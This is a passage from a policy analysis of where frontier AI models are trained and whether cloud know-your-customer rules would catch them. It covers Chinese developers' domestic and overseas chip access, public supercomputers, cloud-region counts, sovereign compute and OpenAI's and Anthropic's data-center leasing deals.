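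Alibaba does not appear to have named the site of any recent Qwen training run. In-house training is most likely, because the company had the chips and the network and no obvious need to pay a competitor. The Hopper pattern in recent Qwen models fits this explanation, but it would fit rented H100s in another country equally well.

Alibaba has also put money into foreign computing. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites Singapore business filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The filings are good evidence of the financing, but they don't show that Alibaba used any of the chips, let alone trained Qwen on them.

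ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to get its computing power in several ways at once. An and colleagues mention that it had built a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs by 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* has since reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Citing three unnamed people, Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other companies have also learned to train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. If so, a regulator that tracked only data center chips would miss some of the training.

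Huawei offers the clearest example of a large training run on Chinese-made hardware. In April 2025, it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its Ascend chips. By the usual formula, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than V4-Pro. Huawei had a commercial interest in showing that its chips could train a large model, but the details are specific enough to make it very likely that a run of this size is possible without Nvidia's chips or any foreign supplier.

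### Zhipu and MiniMax as renters

Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses are the nearest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's filing. Zhipu reported spending roughly 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) on computing services in 2024, about 70% of its research and development budget. MiniMax listed cloud computing for training among its main research costs.

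At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, Zhipu's bill would cover about 105 million chip-hours, enough for around 15 training runs the size of V4-Pro's. Experiments and other work would have taken much of that, and Chinese rental prices may differ. But given the size of the bill, Zhipu almost certainly rented most of the compute it used for research.

The prospectuses are less useful for finding the machines. Hong Kong filings commonly identify large suppliers only by letter, as CoreWeave does with its customers. The prospectuses also cover periods before the companies' latest models, so they can't show whether MiniMax rented the Blackwell chips used for M3 from the same suppliers.

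Zhipu has an extra reason to rent inside China. The US put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and a company on that list risks penalties if it rents controlled chips abroad without a license, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* carried by 华尔街见闻. If Zhipu followed the rules, its suppliers were mostly domestic clouds, which would keep no records that an American regulator could demand.

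### State centers and telecom operators

Chinese local governments and state telecom companies have announced a lot of AI capacity, but there are few records of large training runs on it. In an early case, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 2021 language model trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. State-owned China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained TeleChat2-115B on Chinese-made chips. Training that model's 115 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^24 operations.

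These cases show that state-backed organizations can carry out large training runs, but China Telecom was training its own model with its own computing capacity, much as Google does. None of the eight developers in the table appears to have publicly named a state computing center or telecom operator as the host of its latest model. Some may well use one, since neither side has much reason to publish the contract.

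New campuses attract far more publicity than training runs. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that Envision, a green technology company, opened a data center at Ulanqab in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. The capacity running on opening day may have been much lower. Global Times is a state newspaper, and it presents the site as proof of China's institutional advantages. Envision itself boasted about how many tokens the site could produce, which is a measure of inference.

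Much of China's domestic capacity may be used for inference rather than training. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China by the end of 2025, at least by rated speed. Yet nearly all the leading Chinese models in Unemployment Labs' analysis had weights that matched Nvidia chips. One exception is LongCat-2.0, whose weights show no Nvidia pattern. Its developer, the delivery company Meituan, says it trained the model on specialized AI chips.

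### Small purchases from American clouds

The best-documented case of a Chinese institution renting controlled chips is also one of the smallest. Shenzhen University used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud, and the public learned of it only because Reuters searched Chinese procurement documents. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the case and uses it to argue for customer checks at cloud companies.

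Reuters put the purchase at 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys about 14,000 chip-hours, and V4-Pro would have needed nearly 7 million. The case shows that a Chinese university could get around the chip controls by renting, but it is not evidence that frontier models are trained on American clouds.

It also shows how a customer check could miss the actual user. The university bought its access through an intermediary, so the customer in Amazon's records may have been a small Chinese company. To identify the university, Amazon would have had to ask who was behind the account, and a threshold set for frontier developers would not have required it to ask.

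Procurement records are unusually trustworthy because officials write them to complete a purchase rather than to persuade foreign readers. They show purchases of chips as well as rentals. AsiaOne reports that, according to these records, a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. But private companies such as Moonshot don't publish their purchases, so the records reveal more about universities than about the developers that matter most for frontier training.

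### Large capacity in Southeast Asia and Japan

Several people in the data center industry told *Caijing* that many Chinese companies now train models abroad and run them in China. This makes sense because training needs the best chips, while older or Chinese-made chips can often handle inference. The practice was mostly legal when Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried the *Caijing* article in August 2026, before the November rule on overseas data centers. Exceptions included renting by companies on the Entity List, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and moving the chips to China.

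The region has plenty of data center capacity for such work. In the Malaysian state of Johor, capacity under contract rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. V4-Pro's 5 megawatts would be about 0.2% of that. Most of Johor's capacity presumably serves other customers, and some of it may not be running yet, so the total is little more than evidence that such work could be done there.

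ByteDance's reported 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would provide far more computing power than a university's cloud account. At 40% of peak performance, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or repeat the V4-Pro run in less than four days. It is not publicly known whether ByteDance uses them for training.

Tencent reportedly gained access to a similarly important cluster in Japan. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was using about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, and that another company had signed the contract on Tencent's behalf. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. But the newest Tencent models that Unemployment Labs could read match Hopper chips, so there is no sign yet that Tencent trained a published model in Osaka.

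The most disputed case is Moonshot's. In a July 2026 post, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 by training on its outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

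Kratsios may have had intelligence he couldn't publish, but he was also making the case for an administration that wanted to restrict Chinese developers. The word "likely" leaves open whether the chips in Thailand did any training. The analysis of K3's weights, published almost four months later, supports his claim about the type of chip, because K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, but not his claim about the location.

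Some GB300s have also reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a Chinese data center, linked to a former Megaspeed executive, whose equipment included a rack of 72 GB300s. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China. K3 would have needed roughly 28 to 42 such racks, and the find doesn't show that China had that many in one place.

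*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, and that Moonshot disputes them. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, and 256 B300s would need well over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The B300 also has the wrong number of cores to match K3. Its core count does match a small part of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, so the servers in the documents may have done less demanding work.

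Moonshot was still looking for capacity in the autumn, when it reportedly approached European neoclouds (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted to run its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Three unnamed people told Reuters that other Chinese companies hurried to reserve chips abroad in November because they feared tighter US rules. People who sell or broker capacity have an interest in making demand sound urgent, and an inquiry does not show that a contract was signed.

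### What an American customer check would see

If the United States required American cloud companies to identify large customers at all their data centers, wherever located, the check could cover a Chinese developer that rented from Amazon in Singapore. It would not cover DeepSeek's A100s, Alibaba's own data centers, Zhipu's domestic suppliers or China Telecom. No recent model from the eight developers in the table has been publicly confirmed as trained on an American company's cloud.

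Foreign suppliers would also fall outside the rule. Datasection is Japanese, so an American check would not apply to Tencent's chips in Osaka. It might have found Moonshot in Thailand, depending on who operated the machines there. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began mapping such rentals in August. This suggests that the government did not have a full list of suppliers.

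Some Chinese companies may own chips abroad instead of renting them. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials worried Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. A subsidiary that operates its own chips in Malaysia has no cloud provider to check it. The seller of the chips might know who the parent company is, but it would have no record of how the chips were used afterward.

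Smuggled chips appear in neither kind of record. US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. None of the three has been convicted. A tenth of that sum would buy about 3,600 chips at $70,000 each, the price implied by the reported cost of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. That is more chips than the best estimate for Kimi K3.

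Even where the check applies, a developer could stay below Egan and Heim's starting threshold of about 2 × 10^25 operations at a provider that hosts only part of its work. If developing V4-Pro took two to four times as much compute as its final run, the total would be between 1.9 and 3.9 × 10^25 operations, so a provider that hosted everything would probably have had to identify DeepSeek. A provider that hosted only the final run would have supplied less than half the threshold amount.

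The bill would not have stood out either. At $2 per H100-hour, V4-Pro's final run would cost about $14 million. CoreWeave's customers without advance commitments spent about five times that in the third quarter of 2026, so a run of this size could fit within the small part of its business that long-term contracts don't cover. The threshold in the November rule, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is much better suited to finding developers that train this cheaply.

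## What lists of public supercomputers and cloud regions show

Governments outside China own some of the world's fastest computers. If developers trained frontier models on them, customer checks at cloud companies would miss those runs. The TOP500, the best-known list of supercomputers, ranks them twice a year. In November 2026, machines at three US national laboratories and a German research center ranked second to fifth, behind one in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

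The ranking is a poor guide to AI training because it depends on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, while developers usually train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan's Fugaku with Microsoft's Eagle, which has a similar score on the test but is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The paper adds that owners enter the ranking voluntarily. A cloud company has little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test, or to show competitors how large its cluster is.

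### How the public share fell

Pilz and colleagues made their own list by searching Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", both in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers checked each candidate by hand. They added machines from the TOP500, company announcements and papers about AI models. About 500 machines met the criteria for inclusion, which were being on one campus, using chips suited to AI and having at least 1% of the computing power of the leading AI machine at the time.

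In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset. By March 2025 they owned about 15% and companies about 80%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The computing power of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

The true public share was probably well below 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and it covers governments better than companies because governments are more open about their projects. For example, it includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs. If the dataset included every public machine but only 15% of all capacity, the true public share would have been about 2%.

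The dataset is still available as Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, but Epoch AI now calls it deprecated and refers readers to its data center database. In March 2025, the largest public machine for AI, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. The gap is much wider in the newer database, where Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026, more than 30 times as much as El Capitan. The November TOP500 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this to AI data centers absorbing new hardware.

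Matching the largest training runs to specific machines shows more directly whether any used a public one. Pilz and colleagues tried this for the 25 largest runs known in March 2025, and found a confirmed or plausible match in their dataset for about half. The only public machine among the matches was Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. They write that Mistral "likely used" it for Mistral Large, released in February 2024.

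This match is uncertain. Mistral thanked Leonardo's operators when it released the much smaller Mistral 7B in 2023, so it did have access to the machine, but it also thanked CoreWeave. Mistral Large appears above Llama 3 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, in a list that seems to run from largest to smallest. A training run of that size would have occupied all of Leonardo's roughly 13,800 A100s for six weeks, which is a lot for a research machine to give one company.

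Most of the unmatched runs came from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose suppliers are known from other evidence. One exception is Metabrain, a model from Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. Its host is unclear.

### Models from public and state-backed developers

An international group of researchers trained BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer, using 384 A100s for about three and a half months. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on Alps, the center's main machine. They used up to 4,096 of its roughly 10,800 GH200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H100s.

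The table compares these and other models with a frontier model of the same year. The estimates for the models in the first column are calculated from the developers' own figures with the usual formula. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates.

| Model | Host | Training compute | Frontier model of the same year | Share of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay, owned by the French state | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
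| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Amazon's cloud | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 19% |
| Jais 13B, 2023 | Condor Galaxy 1, built by Cerebras and G42 | 3 × 10^22 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 0.2% |
| Poro 34B, 2024 | LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland | 2 × 10^23 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.5% |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Alps, owned by the Swiss state | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 1.3% |

Falcon and Jais come from the United Arab Emirates, but neither was trained on a machine that the Emirati state owned outright. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s that it rented from Amazon. A customer check at Amazon could in principle have covered the institute. But the project would have stayed below Egan and Heim's starting threshold of about 2 × 10^25 operations even if it had used four times as much compute as the final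 training run.

Apertus took 16 times as much compute to train as BLOOM, while the training compute of the frontier models in the table grew about 200-fold over the same three years. Developers in the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* charts this from Epoch AI's data, by the developer's country rather than the location of the machines.

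A lack of chips doesn't fully explain why public machines haven't produced frontier models. Training Apertus took about two-thirds as much compute as the main training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which by DeepSeek's account was only a few months behind the leaders in reasoning. Alps could repeat DeepSeek's main training in under four weeks if it did nothing else. DeepSeek's advantage over Apertus must have come largely from its methods, data and staff.

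### What a count of cloud regions can show

A government that owns no supercomputer may still have a cloud company's data centers on its territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins mapped these data centers in October 2023. They used the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every cloud region, a group of connected data centers that customers can choose by location. For each region, they noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent.

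The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered V100, A100 or H100 chips. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the other was in the Netherlands. The researchers call countries whose regions offer A100s or H100s, which are suited to training, the "Compute North." The "Compute South" is the 13 countries that offer only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world, where no region offers any of these chips, is the "Compute Desert."

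A 2025 follow-up added three European providers and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the 132 regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 in other countries.

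These counts show which chips a region offers but not how many. A region with a few hundred A100s puts a country in the Compute North just as a region with 50,000 does. Cloud companies keep the numbers secret, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give any. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adopts the method and acknowledges the same limitation. In a newer, automated version, the OECD classifies each location by the best chip available there but still doesn't give quantities.

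The counts also omit most known frontier training sites. Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out private clusters and Google's TPUs. Three of the five largest AI data centers in November 2026 belonged to SpaceX, Oracle and Meta, which neither census covered. The other two belonged to Amazon and Microsoft, but customers can't choose a dedicated campus like New Carlisle from a list of cloud regions.

The researchers justify their focus on public clouds partly by writing that much frontier training is concentrated at Google, Microsoft and Amazon and in their "compute partnerships" with AI companies. Like Heim and colleagues' wording, this description includes models the cloud companies train themselves as well as models AI companies train on rented computing power.

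A government register would be more informative than a list of the cloud regions offered to customers. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details about their capabilities and workloads. This requirement could cover machines that companies keep for their own use.

### Three arrangements called sovereign compute

Governments that want more control over AI often say they are building "sovereign compute." The term can mean a state-owned machine, a state-funded private operator, or a foreign cloud company's local region.

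| Arrangement | Example | Who would check the customer |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned machine | Jean Zay, Alps | The public computing center |
| State-funded private operator | Humain in Saudi Arabia | The operator, which the state may also own |
| Foreign cloud's local region | An Amazon region in Indonesia | The foreign cloud company |

Public computing centers often know more about their users than Egan and Heim's scheme would require. Researchers normally apply for computing time, describe the project and say how many chip-hours they need. But a rule for companies that sell computing might not apply to a center that gives it away. The center may also be one of a model's developers, as with Apertus, and would then be checking itself.

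Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Epoch AI. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. If a Saudi ministry or state company rented them, the Saudi state would own the supplier, use the chips and receive the reports. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus that it will operate with several American companies, so an American operator could have the duty to check customers there.

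The KYC proposals best fit a foreign cloud company's local region, because the company has the customer's account and answers to both its home government and the host country's. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes "sovereign" services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell, which promise more domestic control over infrastructure and data. If a local partner ran the machines and accounts for such a service, the partner would have to do the customer check.

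*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, using investment as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for another 36% of the investment, and without those projects the American share would be 75%. The data ends in 2024. The sample may contain too many state-backed projects because the researchers began by asking a search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each country.

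### Whether a public machine could host a frontier run

The next table shows how long several public machines would take to perform 10^26 operations, which about 32,000 H100s could do in 90 days. The estimates assume that each machine does nothing else and achieves 40% of its peak speed, and that the planned machines use chips as fast as the GB200.

| Machine | Status | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 operations |
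|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | Running | About 44,500 | 44,000 | 66 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Running | About 24,000 | 24,000 | 122 |
| Frontier, United States | Running | About 38,000 | 14,600 | 201 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Running | About 10,800 | 10,800 | 272 |
| Equinox, United States | Announced for 2026 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 117 |
| Solstice, United States | Announced in 2025 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 12 |
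| One European AI gigafactory | Planned | About 100,000 | 250,000 | 12 |

El Capitan has enough chips, but the US government uses it mainly for nuclear weapons research and is unlikely to set that aside for two months to train a commercial model. It also uses AMD chips, which may reach a smaller share of their peak speed in AI training than Nvidia's do. JUPITER is a more plausible host, but many research projects share it. Training Apertus used at most 38% of the Alps supercomputer. With the same share of JUPITER, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten months.

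Solstice is the only machine in the table that might host a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's by the end of 2027. The US Energy Department announced it with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It was not among the top five machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list, so it may not be running yet, or its owner may have chosen not to enter it. The department called the project a public-private partnership. If Oracle operates the machine and rents some of it to AI developers, a customer check could work there much as it would at Abilene.

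The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories would be about as large, but they are at an earlier stage, and few if any are likely to be running by the end of 2027. Public and private investors would share the cost, so who checks the customers would again depend on who operates each gigafactory.

Smaller runs would fit easily on existing public machines. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days would need about 13% of JUPITER or 30% of Alps. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so a public center could probably host a frontier training run if a skilled enough developer applied for computing time. The host government could learn of the run from the application, but other governments would depend on the host to tell them.

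## What announced plans say about leaving rented clouds

Public supercomputers are unlikely to take much frontier training away from cloud companies, but sites planned by the developers might. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their computing power at the end of 2025, and both have since announced large sites outside the big clouds. If those sites replace rented capacity, the premise that developers will keep renting from cloud companies will be wrong.

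### How two earlier announcements turned out

The progress of two older plans gives some idea of how far to trust the new ones. In January 2025, OpenAI aimed to secure 10 gigawatts for Stargate by 2029. By late November 2026, nearly all of Stargate's Abilene campus was running, with about 0.8 gigawatts of power for computing, so one site had delivered about a twelfth of the goal in under two years.

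Stargate has done much less to make OpenAI an owner. Oracle owns and runs the machines in Abilene, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion there. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) links the departure of OpenAI's data center chief in August to a move away from Stargate and toward leasing from clouds. Two months later, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its compute and data center units, according to Constantin's *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (2026). xAI built its own data centers, so OpenAI may want to do the same, but staff changes are weak evidence that it plans either to lease or to build.

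In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified $49.7 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion to buy chips and $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites. Other companies borrowed all of it. Construction lags behind the financing, but Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic says its first site of this kind began running in 2026.

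In both cases, a large announced plan was fairly good evidence that capacity would follow but poor evidence that the developer would own the chips, though two cases are not many. xAI is the exception, since it went from renting to owning in less than a year.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic uses the name Anthropic Direct for getting computing power without going through the large clouds. Its partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Forlini reports that Anthropic then leases the capacity for five years, paying $125.2 billion in rent, excluding interest. Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute spending and to save money in the long run.

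Press accounts differ on who owns the chips. Forlini writes that Anthropic will lease computing from the partners that manage the sites. Global Data Center Hub, which quotes the share filing at more length, reports that Anthropic leases the chips directly and puts them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. The second account is probably right, because Anthropic's chip leases usually run for five years, while its leases on buildings and power run for ten to 20. The $125.2 billion is therefore probably rent for chips, and the $161 billion reported for TPU leases through Broadcom may be the same obligation with interest included.

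| Layer | Who holds it under Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power | Data center developers and their investors |
| Chips | Leasing companies |
| Daily operation of the site | Partners such as Fluidstack |
| Software that assigns work to chips | Probably Anthropic |

Anthropic will therefore own few of the chips, and another company will operate the sites. "Operated on its behalf" could mean that Fluidstack runs the machines as a cloud company does, with accounts and a record of chip-hours. It could also mean that Fluidstack only keeps the power on and replaces broken parts, while Anthropic's staff control everything that runs on the chips. The second arrangement is plausible because Anthropic already has its own software for distributing work among suppliers. In that case, Fluidstack could still shut the site down, but it would know little about the training.

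In June 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centers, according to a summary by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totaling more than a gigawatt. Its plans may have changed by October, when it described partners managing the sites, or the June report may have used "manage" loosely.

The first large deal of this kind cost $34.5 billion for a little more than a gigawatt of TPUs. At that price, and if the rent covers the full cost of the chips, the $125.2 billion would pay for at least 3.6 gigawatts through Anthropic Direct. That is about two and a half times OpenAI's estimate of all the power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But according to Parekh, Anthropic plans to go from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 15 in 2028. The leases signed so far would cover only about a quarter of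 the 2028 total, so Anthropic would still need a lot of capacity from clouds or further leases.

Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." It can lease a building today and install whichever of its four chip families is available when construction ends. Some of its power and data center contracts last 20 years. Some planned sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic will pay the fuel costs with no cap. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's power purchases. Anthropic will be a tenant at these sites, but it has taken on many of the risks an owner would normally bear.

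A newer partnership follows the same pattern. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Macquarie Asset Management funds will own it with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The partners gave no sites, dates or amounts of money, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*. Theseus is therefore much weaker evidence so far than the leases that lenders have already financed.

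### The company that buys Anthropic's chips

AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction. It buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Apollo-managed funds lead its lenders, along with Blackstone and several banks, according to Epoch AI. The vehicle repays them from Anthropic's rent, and the TPU racks are collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and they should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Separate loans pay for the buildings.

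| Link in the chain | Chips | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and banks | Other institutional investors |
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Owner | AI XPV Platform | Separate project companies at five sites |
| Tenant | Anthropic | Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic |
| Supporter if the tenant stops paying | Broadcom, for $30 billion of the debt | Google |
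| User | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Broadcom's support makes the loan cheaper. Broadcom backs $24 billion of the loan, which carries 5.75% interest, and another $6 billion, which pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing and carries 8.5% interest. On $24 billion, the 2.75-point gap between 5.75% and 8.5% comes to $660 million a year, but this overstates the value of Broadcom's promise alone because the lenders without backing are also repaid last.

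If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the lenders it backs are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. A gigawatt of chips could therefore pass to a new user without the buildings changing owners.

Broadcom also finances Anthropic more directly, through $42 billion of notes whose interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

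Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone call the deal the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $690 billion. The news site Forkast reports a preliminary follow-on deal of $36 billion, which would bring the total to about $71 billion, roughly a tenth of the $690 billion. The method has worked once at very large scale, but the lenders would have to repeat it many times to change where most frontier developers get their chips.

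### The campuses OpenAI wants to own or lease

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic toward owning a site. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, published in July 2026, OpenAI said it was designing and developing a campus in Georgia called Project Camellia. It is contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI has also reportedly bought the land, which is much stronger evidence of ownership than a press release. County records show that it paid $773.6 million, according to a headline in the local paper that also published *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

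OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it will buy the chips for its Effingham County project, lease them or let a cloud company install its own. *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (Lannigan, 2026) puts the project's cost at $20 billion, while *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts it at $30 billion. Neither amount would cover both the buildings and the chips. Lenders provided about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the data centers alone at Anthropic's five sites. At that rate, 3.2 gigawatts of data centers would cost about $34 billion, and the chips could cost around $100 billion more.

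SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate OpenAI's other new campus, in Ohio. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August. The plan includes at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, with the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity due in 2028 and construction continuing through 2032. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss.

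SB Energy will operate the campus, but that doesn't tell us who will operate the computers inside it. If OpenAI runs them, SB Energy will be much like Meta's landlord at Hyperion, with no obvious way to measure training. If Oracle or another cloud company runs them, the arrangement will be more like Abilene.

OpenAI seems to expect to own more sites. On November 5, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, OpenAI made promises to the communities where it builds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the promises apply to future US campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates" and include paying the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure. OpenAI would have little reason to make these promises if it didn't intend to own campuses, but they don't commit it to building any particular site.

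Local and national politics could slow these plans. Effingham County's commissioners approved the Georgia site plan in November but put off a decision on a data center moratorium until January, and OpenAI still needs further approvals before construction. After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers did well in the midterm elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Two days later, Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that finance chief Sarah Friar said the expansion would continue. Both reports can be accurate, since a company can keep building and still expect to finish later.

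### Reasons to leave the clouds and reasons to stay

Cost is one reason to leave rented clouds. Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs 12+ Preliminary U.S. Data‑Center Leases Totaling Over 1 GW*, a summary of press reports from June, gives avoiding cloud companies' mark-ups as a motive for Anthropic's leases. Cloud customers pay partly for the freedom to stop renting, which is worth little to a developer that needs every chip around the clock for years.

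Renting compute at short notice is especially expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic would have broken even if that compute had cost about 11% less. But its multi-year cloud contracts are much cheaper, so the short-term figures overstate what it could save by leaving the clouds altogether.

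Anthropic also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Anthropic Direct solves only part of that problem, because Anthropic could leave Google's data centers and still need Google's chips and money. Google would no longer see how Anthropic used machines that Google didn't run, but it would still design the TPUs and support Fluidstack's rent. According to Rijo, Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

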